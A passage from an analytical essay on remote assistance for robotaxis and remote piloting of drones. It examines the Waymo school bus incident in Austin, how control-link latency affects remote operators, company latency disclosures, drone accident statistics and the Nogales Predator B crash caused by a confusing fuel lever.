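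Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is to be expected because the reports cover only crashes. Without the number of successful interventions, nobody outside Tesla can work out how often interventions fail. The speeds were all within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which probably reduced the damage, but the limit doesn't give the operator a better view of obstacles such as a stump.

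Markey asked each company about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla's 26 March reply left out that question, although two of the three crashes had already happened. They became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. Motional said it had never had such a crash or near miss, while Waymo treated the question as confidential.

### The school bus in Austin

In the Tesla crashes, a person set a stationary car moving. Something similar happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, except that the person only answered a question. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

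In clear weather and daylight, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for such a bus.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same, and there was no crash.

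So six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and the other five presumably had human drivers. The Waymo was doing better than most of the traffic around it until the assistant replied. In Austin the computer accepted a person's wrong label for what was in front of it, the reverse of what happened at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

The NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises two possible explanations that seem unlikely: the assistant may not have held a US driving licence, or a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. The assistant worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the prompt, so a lag of a fraction of a second should not have hidden the bus's signals. Other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive,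 but that is a guess.

The case came eight weeks after Waymo said it had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses. The company had filed a recall in December 2025 for software that could let a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping. Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses.

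In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', based on what he called a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Neither he nor Peña gave figures that would settle the comparison. The drivers of the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street broke this law too, but that incident doesn't show how often human drivers break it per school bus they meet. Koopman also criticised Waymo for refusing the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours.

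The federal investigations are still open. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also looking at a Waymo that passed a school bus on 25 March. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, or early 2027 at the soonest, and none seems to have appeared yet.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The number of these incidents that involved a remote assistant is not public.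 If most did not, better remote assistance would fix only a small part of the problem.

### Why the car did not refuse the answer

The Waymo that held back from a suggested path to let a cyclist cross had detected the cyclist with its own sensors.

In Austin, the car requested help determining whether the bus had active signals, and the assistant answered that it did not. Once the software accepted that answer, it treated the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle in a lane on the other side of the road, which is legal to pass. If the Waymo's own lane was clear, a check for obstacles would not have caught the mistake, because the mistake was in the information the check relied on.

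Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a car can check guidance only with its sensors and software. If these can't settle a question, they can't reliably reject a wrong answer to it.

Markey's office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This seems right for advice about facts, but applying it to suggested paths would go too far, since nothing in the case suggests that a Waymo would follow one into a pedestrian.

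The car's level of confidence is also unclear. Waymo says its software may request help even when it could confidently proceed, so the car may have identified the signals correctly and requested only confirmation. That would make the outcome worse, because a single word would have overridden a correct identification.

Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are on, and assistants get such questions wrong once in a hundred times. The odds that the signals are on start at 9 to 1. A "No" from an assistant is 99 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show that software which treats assistants as very reliable will often abandon a fairly confident judgment on one person's word, even when it applies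 the formula correctly.

### A better question

An 8% chance that the signals are on is far too high for driving past a bus that may be loading children. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should move only when the probability is below about 0.1%. In the example, a second assistant who also answered "No" would lower the probability to 0.09%, just under the limit.

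That assumes the two assistants make their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake, so the second assistant should at least not know what the first said, and should preferably see a different camera view.

The prompt could also be clearer. "No" might mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that it is one with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals, and the software needs to treat each answer differently. It would help to ask separately about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, and to add a "can't tell" button that keeps the car where it is. If the assistant then reported no stop arm but the car's cameras had detected one, the software could act on that specific contradiction.

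Waymo could also have its cars ask less often. The law requires a car to wait while a school bus is loading, which usually doesn't take long. The car could stay put until the bus withdraws its stop arms or drives away, and send a request only if the bus hasn't moved for several minutes. It would sometimes wait behind a parked, empty bus for longer than a human driver would, and annoy the people behind it. That seems acceptable near children, though the same rule would work poorly for a car blocking a fire engine.

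Koopman lists five steps for safe remote help in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026): (1) the car detects an unusual situation and reduces the risk, (2) it calls for help over a reliable connection, (3) a skilled assistant is available, (4) the assistant understands the situation, and (5) the assistant has the authority to act or to pass the problem on. In Austin the car stopped and called, and somebody answered. The assistant probably misunderstood the scene, which is a failure at the fourth step. A further check by the car can catch that mistake only if the car has its own evidence.

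These measures can all make wrong answers rarer or less harmful, but each takes time. If assistants have to confirm too many obvious things, they may start confirming without checking.

### Waymo's objection to the aviation comparison

Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who also plan routes around the weather and oversee an aircraft's mechanical condition. It says its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

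The Austin case supports this description. According to the NTSB, the assistant became involved only after the car had stopped and sent its prompt. Research on bored drone crews therefore has little bearing on the assistant's job.

But the case also shows that an assistant can affect safety without monitoring the car. In Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, a supervisor watches the system and has to notice trouble unprompted, while a person in the "decide and approve" role waits for the system to ask for a decision, such as whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus. That person is responsible only for making the decision carefully.

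He supports this by arguing that there is no point in asking unless the answer can change what the car does, and if it can, the person who gives it plays a part in safety. The argument holds even if the answer seldom changes anything. Waymo could reply that such a second opinion is still worth having, as in medicine, but when the opinion does change the outcome, the person who gave it has helped to decide that outcome. In Austin, the stationary car began moving after it received the answer.

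The Reaper crew in Nevada is a closer comparison than the dispatcher, because the crew also joined partway through and did not know something about the aircraft's settings. A Waymo assistant joins partway through with one car after another, although the car can usually wait while the assistant looks.

The objection fits some remote staff better than others. Zoox told Markey that its staff do monitor its cars, although they give guidance only on request. At Waymo, the work after a collision looks more like dispatching. When one of its cars struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

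Changing Lanes prefers to compare the assistants to air traffic controllers, because the assistants help with ambiguous situations and do not steer. The comparison is meant to defend Waymo, but it also implies that the assistants have some responsibility for safety, as air traffic controllers do even though they don't steer aircraft.

### The two road roles in law

California's 2026 regulations, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. A **remote assistant** gives a car information or advice so it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also give the car new goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A **remote driver** performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear. Both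 jobs count as "remote operations support", which also includes dispatching and customer support.

Tesla's operators are clearly remote drivers under this definition when they take direct control. Waymo's 2 mph prompt is harder to classify. A person sets the car moving, but the speed and steering angles are fixed, which is more like pressing a button than driving.

The Austin assistant gave information by answering a question, but doing so in real time for a robotaxi in service could also count as performing part of the driving task, which would make the assistant a remote driver. California's definition of the dynamic driving task includes monitoring the road through "object and event detection, recognition, classification", and deciding whether a bus has its signals on is a fairly good example of classification.

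Koopman had already made much the same argument about traffic lights. In his view, an assistant who tells a car the colour of a light is doing some of the driving, even though Waymo describes the answer as just one more input to the software. Such an input seems to have mattered in at least one case. Axios' *Future of Mobility* recounts that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow on the video but had already turned red.

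The more natural reading of California's text is still that the Austin worker was an assistant, not a driver. The regulators listed steering, braking, acceleration and gear changes as examples of remote driving, and they explicitly allowed assistants to provide information. If providing any useful fact about the road made someone a driver, hardly anyone would count as an assistant. The overlap between the two roles matters mainly because companies treat the label as settling how much responsibility the person has, though nothing in the definition of an assistant implies that the advice is unimportant.

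Germany divides the work differently. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires each of them to have a **technical supervisor** (*Technische Aufsicht*), who can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres but does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example, it should stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and it would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must refuse even an approved manoeuvre if it would put people at risk. Remote steering falls under a separate ordinance, which has allowed it on a trial basis since December 2025.

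This resembles the way Motional's cars send a plan for approval. On East Oltorf Street, the assistant would have had to decide whether the car could safely drive past the bus, instead of whether the bus had active signals. An assistant who had misread the bus might still have approved driving past. But the assistant would at least have had to look for children, and a person who can't see enough to decide has a legal duty to leave the car where it is.

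## Allowing for delay on the control link

Even a remote assistant who reads a scene correctly sees it slightly late, and the car gets the answer later still. Companies usually quote their latency, the time a signal takes to pass one way between vehicle and human. That is only part of the delay between something happening on the road and the vehicle acting on a person's response to it. The full sequence is:

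1. **Sensing and encoding.** A camera records the scene and a computer compresses the video. At 30 frames a second, a change can go unrecorded for up to 33 milliseconds (ms).
2. **Transmission to the person.** The video travels by radio, cable or satellite, and another computer decodes and displays it.
3. **Reaction.** The person notices what the picture shows.
4. **Decision.** The person works out what to do and enters it.
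5. **Return transmission.** The command or answer travels back.
6. **Execution.** The vehicle runs any checks, and its steering, brakes or control surfaces respond.

A robotaxi's request may also have to wait for an available assistant. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and delayed the answers, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS.

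The human operator's response usually takes much longer than the transmission. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres during a 250 ms transmission delay, but about 67 metres while someone takes five seconds to decide. For drones, though, the transmission delay alone was long enough to make hand-flying hard.

### Half a second by satellite, and why crews met two

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays at one point in the sky. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km a second and take 119 ms to reach it. A pilot's command goes up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, which takes 239 ms. The video that shows the result then makes the same trip in reverse, for a total of 477 ms.

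That is the minimum delay, when the ground station and the aircraft are both directly below the satellite. If both are near the edge of its coverage, each leg is closer to 41,700 km and the total rises to about 556 ms. Better electronics can't reduce this delay, because it depends only on distance and the speed of light.

Drone crews waited about two seconds between moving the stick and seeing the aircraft respond. Part of this delay came from the cable between the United States and the relay station in Germany that passed their signals to the satellite. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so 9,000 km of cable adds about 45 ms each way. Distance, including the satellite link, explains roughly 0.6 seconds in total. The remaining 1.4 seconds or so presumably came from compressing, encrypting, relaying and displaying the video, and from the aircraft's own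 response, though no public breakdown seems to exist.

Delay in a control loop makes a pilot's corrections too large as well as late. A pilot who sees the nose drop pulls back on the stick, sees nothing happen, and pulls harder. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the pilot has pulled too far and has to correct the other way. William Ferrell, who studied remote manipulator arms at MIT in the 1960s, found that people cope with delay by making a small movement and waiting to see the result. That works for a robot arm or a car at walking pace, but not for an aircraft landing at 80 knots, which covers about 82 metres in two seconds.

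### Local crews, then automatic landing

The Air Force first dealt with the delay by leaving take-off and landing to the launch and recovery crew, whose direct radio signal takes a third of a millisecond to cover 100 km. The distant crew flies only the cruise, where a late command rarely matters.

The next step was to automate take-offs and landings fully. Cummings (2010) reported that the Air Force had recently ordered this, and that the Army had done it from the start. Air Force pilots flew their drones with a joystick, while Army operators commanded drones with the same capabilities by pointing and clicking. She attributed roughly half of all Predator accidents to pilot error, and argued that delay made manual flying much riskier.

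StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009) made a similar comparison, reporting that the Air Force had lost about a third of its drones to equipment problems and operator errors, while the Army's loss rate was less than half that. It estimated that automatic landing software would cut the Air Force's losses by at least 25%. The estimate is rough because StrategyPage, a military news site, published no method, and the two services also differed in their missions and in how they chose operators.

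Bad Predator landings are also hard to blame on the satellite, because local crews, who had no satellite delay, normally landed the aircraft. Those crews still had some delay from video processing, but they also had a narrow view from a nose camera and could not feel the aircraft move. Automatic landing helps with all of these problems, so we can't tell from its success how much of the trouble came from delay.

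Once software does the landing, the crew no longer needs to be nearby, because a two-second delay matters little when the crew only gives the order to land. The Air Force has since launched and landed Reapers this way by satellite. Runway accidents still happen, including a take-off crash in 2024.

### Sixteen times the accident rate of fighters

Cummings has put the accident rate of early drones at 16 times that of fighter jets. The source of this figure is unclear, and it fits badly with her earlier Senate testimony, *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy* (Cummings, 2014). Using data from the Air Force Safety Center and a business aviation association, she testified that drones had been "more than twice as likely" as crewed aircraft to have an accident in their first five years, and 25% more likely after fifteen.

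She told the senators that the Predator's annual rate had by then dropped below the averages for crewed fighters and crewed bombers. She also called the usual comparison "apples-to-oranges" because crewed aviation had had a century to become safe.

Lemondronor's *UAV safety trends* (2012), a blog post, quotes a 2003 Congressional Research Service report that put the drone accident rate at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. The post also cites 2012 Air Force data showing that Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks had accident rates very close to those of F-16s and F-22s when each type was compared at a similar number of total hours flown.

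These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because the ratio depends on which drones and crewed aircraft are compared, which years are covered, and how costly an accident has to be to count. A ratio of sixteen may well be right for some early period.

Even so, the claim doesn't show much about delay. Suppose the rate was 16 times that of fighters, pilot error caused half of the accidents, and delay caused every one of those errors, which surely overstates its role. Without any delay, the rate would still have been eight times that of fighters. The early drones were also cheap, experimental, single-engine aircraft, and some would have crashed even with the pilot on board. The claim supports a general warning about rushing a new remote system into service better than it supports a specific one about delay.

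### Remote driving under delay

Experiments on remote driving give more direct evidence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote that research suggests a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cited *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*, by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019). In that study, 28 people drove through several scenarios in a simulator with different delays. Their driving was already worse at about 300 ms, and they lost confidence in remote driving during the study.

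"Dangerous" overstates this result, since people can drive worse in a simulator without coming close to a crash. The result is also hard to compare with company figures, because the delay a driver experiences, from turning the wheel to seeing the car turn, includes transmission in both directions, while most companies quote the delay in one direction.

A newer experiment points to a similar range. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) studied people steering a small mobile robot, apparently ten of them at six levels of delay, judging by its statistics. Both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms, which the paper treats as a threshold, and accuracy kept getting worse as the delay grew. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect below 200 ms, so 200 ms is not a proven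 safe limit. Delay is also less of a problem when steering a slow robot than when steering a car.

Tests with real cars show that the car's own steering system can add to the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared a remote driver's steering commands with the car's actual steering over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was usually low but reached 750 ms, and the steering system accounted for much of the response time, which a faster network would not fix. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). At that speed, the car would travel about 4.2 metres during the longest lag.

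Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving is close to theirs, so it looks sensible. The limit does not make remote driving safe by itself, because Tesla's operators hit a fence and a barricade while driving below it.

Delay can also impair driving without a human in the loop. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used a testbed to examine how network delay affects camera-based lane keeping. As the title indicates, performance does not decline linearly with delay. Average latency is therefore a poor guide to safety, because a few long delays can do more harm than many short ones.

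Researchers disagree about how much variation in delay matters. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), which measured cellular networks and a short-range radio standard for vehicles, cites several earlier studies in which people tolerated a small, steady delay better than a highly variable one. This is plausible, since a driver can learn to steer slightly early when the delay is constant. But Neumeier and colleagues found that variable delay did not consistently make driving worse. The effect probably depends on how much the delay varies and whether drivers have enough time to get used to a steady delay.

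### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

Experiments can isolate the effects of delay, but they can't show how often it matters in ordinary work. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) is more useful for that. It examined 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to step in because of something the remote driver did. The problems it lists include latency and the loss of the physical feel of the car.

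*Learning from Disengagements* (2025) looked at traffic lights turning red as the car approaches, a situation in which delay ought to matter a great deal. Such cases made up 7.65% of the interventions, which is 14 if the total was the same 183. Nine of the 14 would then have happened above 19 mph. In 71.4% of cases the remote driver made the wrong decision, by trying to cross or braking too hard. In the other 28.6% the driver responded too late, too slowly or not at all.

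Bad decisions outnumbered late responses by about ten to four. Delay may still have contributed to some bad decisions, because a driver who sees the light change late has less room to brake gently. The study counts only the times the safety driver stepped in, so it doesn't give a rate of mistakes per traffic light.

### What the companies reported

Markey asked all seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The table combines their letters with the later correspondence that his office reported.

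| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

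Tesla's omission matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars directly. Tesla also hasn't said how good the connection must be before a car accepts direct control.

The figures are hard to rank because Waymo's medians don't show how long the slowest half of its messages take, and the companies may not all have included the time for encoding and displaying video. Motional's figures show why both directions matter, since the heavy video stream takes almost four times as long as the short reply. Doubling Waymo's medians gives a round trip of roughly 300 ms for its American centres and 500 ms for those abroad. By the standard of the experiments, steering a car from the Philippines would be a bad idea, and Waymo says it doesn't drive its cars remotely because remote driving is sensitive to latency.

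The whole exchange takes seconds on average, as Waymo acknowledges in its letter to Markey. Waymo also describes its connection as being as fast as the blink of an eye, which is accurate only for the signal.

Waymo says physical distance affects latency much less than the network route does, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher.

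Both observations are compatible with simple physics. A thousand miles of fibre adds only about 8 ms, which would hardly show in figures rounded to the nearest 50 ms, so the American centres are a weak test of how distance affects delay. The Philippines are about 11,000 km from California, which adds at least 55 ms. Distance therefore explains at least half of the extra 100 ms, and the network route explains the rest. But saving 100 ms each way would barely shorten an exchange that takes several seconds.

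### The light that had turned red

In Cummings's main example of latency on the road, a Waymo operator saw a yellow light and ordered a left turn, but the light was already red. According to Axios, she thinks it would help to base Waymo's assistants closer than the Philippines.

The closest thing to a primary account is a crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA in January 2024. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection in San Francisco, then "started to proceed forward while facing a red traffic light". It detected a moped crossing from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries.

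The report does not mention a remote operator, a yellow light, a left turn or a delay. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the January 2024 incident to an incorrect command from a remote operator and cites a Forbes article. This is probably the incident Cummings means, but she seems to be the only source for the explanation that the video was out of date.

If that explanation is right, we still need to know which part of the delay was responsible. A yellow light lasts about four seconds. If the assistant looked at a random moment during the yellow, and the only delay was a 500 ms round trip, the light would turn red before the car acted about 12.5% of the time. With a 300 ms round trip, this would be 7.5%.

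If the assistant also takes three seconds to look, decide and answer, the chance of a red light rises to 87.5% with the overseas connection and 82.5% with the American one. Moving the assistant to Arizona would help a little, but the light would still usually be red. These numbers are illustrative, and an unusually slow connection could have made transmission matter much more. Waymo has not published the latency for this case or the assistant's location.

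The instruction itself also looks doubtful, and a faster connection would only have delivered it sooner. A car already stopped at a light has little reason to set off on yellow, since red follows within seconds.

The last chance to prevent the mistake came at the intersection, where the car could have checked the light again before carrying out the assistant's instruction. Either it did not identify the red light, or it did and gave the instruction more weight. As with the school bus in Austin, the public evidence doesn't show which.

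### Whether advice can wait

Waymo generally responds to worries about latency by saying that its cars keep driving while they wait and check any suggestion before following it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of ways to guide automated cars through roadworks, similarly argues that delay should do less harm to remote assistance than to remote driving, because the car controls its own speed and brakes. The study gave this as a reason to focus on assistance and did not test it. The reasoning is sound for collisions, since a suggested path that is three seconds out of date is harmless if the car can see what has since moved into it.

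The reply works less well for answers about facts, as the school bus case in Austin showed. The important factor for those answers is how long they stay true.

| Question | How long the answer usually stays true |
|---|---|
| Which lane do these cones close? | Hours |
| Is this parked lorry going to move? | Minutes |
| Is this school bus loading children? | Up to a minute or so |
| Is this light still yellow? | A few seconds |
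| Is there a gap in the traffic now? | A second or two |

These durations are rough, but they differ by a factor of thousands. An assistant always needs a few seconds to think, which is too long for advice about a traffic light, whereas advice about cones is still useful after a delay of 250 ms or even a minute.

Waymo once made much the same distinction. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) stated that the software did not require remote assistance for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive". The colour of a traffic light is both, whether or not the software strictly needs a remote worker to identify it.

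Motional's cars usually stop or slow right down before they ask for help, so "keeps driving" can also mean very little driving. This is sensible, because a car that carried on at 30 mph might pass the obstacle before anyone replied. But a slow reply then leaves the road blocked instead of risking a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which stopping was the problem, and notes that in many of them emergency workers had to contact remote assistance or disable the car by hand. For an ambulance behind a stopped robotaxi, the relevant delay is the whole time until the car moves.

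Markey's office notes that no research or federal standard has identified how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A single limit in milliseconds would probably be the wrong standard, because it would apply equally to cones and traffic lights and would leave out the remote assistant's thinking time, which is most of the delay.

A better approach would be to put an expiry time on each answer. The car would record when its camera took the picture the assistant saw, and discard the answer if too much time had passed for that type of question. May Mobility told Markey that its system already blocks expired commands, though it mentioned this as a security measure and did not say how soon a command expires. Stricter limits would discard more answers and keep more cars waiting. For a traffic light, the limit would have to be so short that hardly any assistant could meet it, and the car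 would do better to wait for a green light it can recognise itself.

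## Designing the control station and handing over control

An operator who misreads the controls can wreck the vehicle even if the command arrives in time. Axios relays Cummings's example of a drone crew who shut down their engine when they meant to launch a missile. She thinks confusing controls led to many of the military's drone crashes. The accident records support this for individual crashes, but they don't clearly show how many crashes confusing controls caused.

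### Counting the crashes

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), the Federal Aviation Administration review that includes the runaway Global Hawk, gives the fullest early count of accidents. It covers 74 Army accidents from 1989 to 2004, 239 Navy accidents from 1986 to 2002, and 15 Air Force accidents from 1999 to 2003. The Air Force published only its most serious cases, generally those with at least $1 million in damage or a destroyed aircraft. Many of the other records were a single sentence, partly because the services saw little reason to investigate the loss of a cheap aircraft in detail.

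Williams first recorded whether each accident involved human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or an unknown cause. An accident could fall under more than one category. Williams then sorted the human-factors accidents by type of problem, such as a poor display, an ineffective alarm, a skipped procedure or a bad landing. Both steps relied partly on personal judgment.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common human-factors problem |
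|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing errors (7) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | Four problems tied, with 2 accidents each |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing errors (46) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural errors (6) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | Mission planning (1) |

Williams's percentages for particular problems apply only to accidents already classed as human-factors ones, so they are easy to misread. Display design was a problem in two of the Shadow's five human-factors accidents, which is 40% of those but 8% of all 24 Shadow accidents. For the Predator, it was a problem in two of the eight human-factors accidents, or 17% of all twelve Predator accidents.

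Some of the samples are also tiny. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 12 runs from about 35% to 90%. One more accident like the runaway Global Hawk would have raised the share for that aircraft from 33% to 50%.

Comparing the aircraft shows that the design of the controls had a large effect on which mistakes people made. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter and the Pioneer by sight, using a controller much like a model-aircraft hobbyist's for the Hunter. Whenever the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. Landing errors were by far the most common human-factors problem for both aircraft. The Shadow, which landed automatically, had no accidents from such errors, although its landing system failed in six accidents.

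### Why the counts disagree

Other studies from the same period reached very different percentages. Aviation Today reported on a March 2005 Air Force study that found human factors in 133 of 221 drone mishaps (60.2%) from 1994 to 2003. It also cited a 2003 Pentagon study that put human error at 17%. Williams's figures for the five aircraft add up to 97 out of 310, or 31%.

Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of human factors. The 2005 study reanalysed existing records with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which also counts failures by supervisors and organisations. A crash can therefore count as involving human factors even if the crew flew well. The study also excluded mishaps that cost $20,000 or less, and it covered a different mix of aircraft and years.

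Flight International described another Air Force study, which covered only Predator crashes that cost over $1 million. In that study, mechanical failures accounted for 12 of the 15 crashes from 1997 to 2003, and human factors accounted for 12 of the 15 from 2004 to 2006. Williams had found human factors in 8 of 12 Predator accidents during the earlier period.

The findings conflict partly because Williams could count an accident under several causes, while the Air Force study seems to have assigned each crash a primary cause. If an engine failed and the crew then handled it badly, Williams could record both causes, but the Air Force might record only the engine failure.

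That can't be the whole explanation, though. If Williams's 12 crashes were among the Air Force's 15, the Air Force counted at least nine of them as mechanical. Williams recorded a problem with the aircraft or its maintenance in seven at most, so the two must have disagreed about the causes of at least two crashes.

The shift towards human causes after 2003 is hard to interpret too. The study put the crash rate at 32 per 100,000 flight hours, down from a peak of more than 40. Twenty per cent of 40 is 8, and 80% of 32 is about 26, so human-caused crashes seem to have become roughly three times as common per hour flown. More reliable engines alone would raise the human share of crashes but would not explain this increase. Newer crews may have made more mistakes, or investigators may have become more willing to blame crews. With only 15 crashes in each period, it is hard to tell.

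None of these studies estimates how many crashes better controls would have prevented. To estimate that, we have to look at what went wrong in particular accidents.

### When the same control does something else

Mode confusion is a human error caused by misjudging which state the automation is in. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists several design flaws that can cause it. The user may misread the interface, or the automation may change mode without a command or without signalling the change. The automation may also behave the same way in every mode except one, which misleads people who have learned the usual pattern.

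An Army Hunter had an accident of this kind. Its pilot normally set the altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs in the ground station, and the autopilot flew the aircraft to match. Before the accident, a member of the ground crew had switched the autopilot off. The station didn't display the autopilot's status, so the pilot didn't notice. The knobs looked the same as when the autopilot was on, although they presumably no longer had the same effect.

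The Predator's autopilot could cause the opposite problem. The pilot's stick had no effect while the autopilot was on, and the pilot's main display did not show whether it was on. Switching it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. A Predator cruising at 70 knots covers about 250 metres in that time. Williams took these details about the autopilot from an Air Force analyst, Anthony Tvaryanas, and also cited a complaint that the key sequence for the aircraft's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine.

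A better display would help with all of this only if it showed the aircraft's actual state. The Reaper crew in Nevada who unknowingly activated a preset altitude needed to know both what their aircraft was doing and what it was about to do.

### The fuel lever at Nogales

The clearest case of a dangerous control comes from a civilian drone. On 25 April 2006, at about 3:50 a.m., a Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but nobody was hurt. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which used it to watch the border. This account follows the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection.

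The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the pilot's console, pushing a lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and stopped the engine. The matching lever on the camera console adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console. The lever that adjusted the camera's iris would then control the fuel, so a checklist required the pilot to push it forward before the transfer.

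That night the pilot's console froze, and the pilot transferred control to the camera console without using the checklist. The lever on that console was in its middle position, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, because the camera operator had no use for it. A lower screen showed engine faults but mixed them with other highlighted warnings, in no order of urgency. The station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen as well.

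It had not. The investigators concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. Instead, the pilot started the lost-link procedure, and the aircraft glided too low for the ground station's radio to reach it.

The NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, whom this pilot needed in order to fly the aircraft. The NTSB listed the repeated console freezes as a factor. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), both on the NTSB's staff, counted nine freezes in three months, including two earlier that day. The operator had treated them as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. The pilot had only 27 hours on this model, and the older Predator's console had no such lever.

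In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew testing a very similar aircraft lost their engine in the same way, but had enough height to restart it. Williams described the incident that December, 16 months before the Nogales crash, and recommended that staff who receive an aircraft should know which commands their station will send once it takes over. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), published in the month of the crash, listed transfers between control stations as one of three main types of flight-control problem.

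After the accident, a proposed redesign would have blocked any transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would probably have saved the aircraft, but it could prevent a pilot from transferring control away from a frozen console in an emergency. It seems better for the receiving console to leave the fuel valve as it was until the pilot deliberately closes it.

### Throttles in the wrong position

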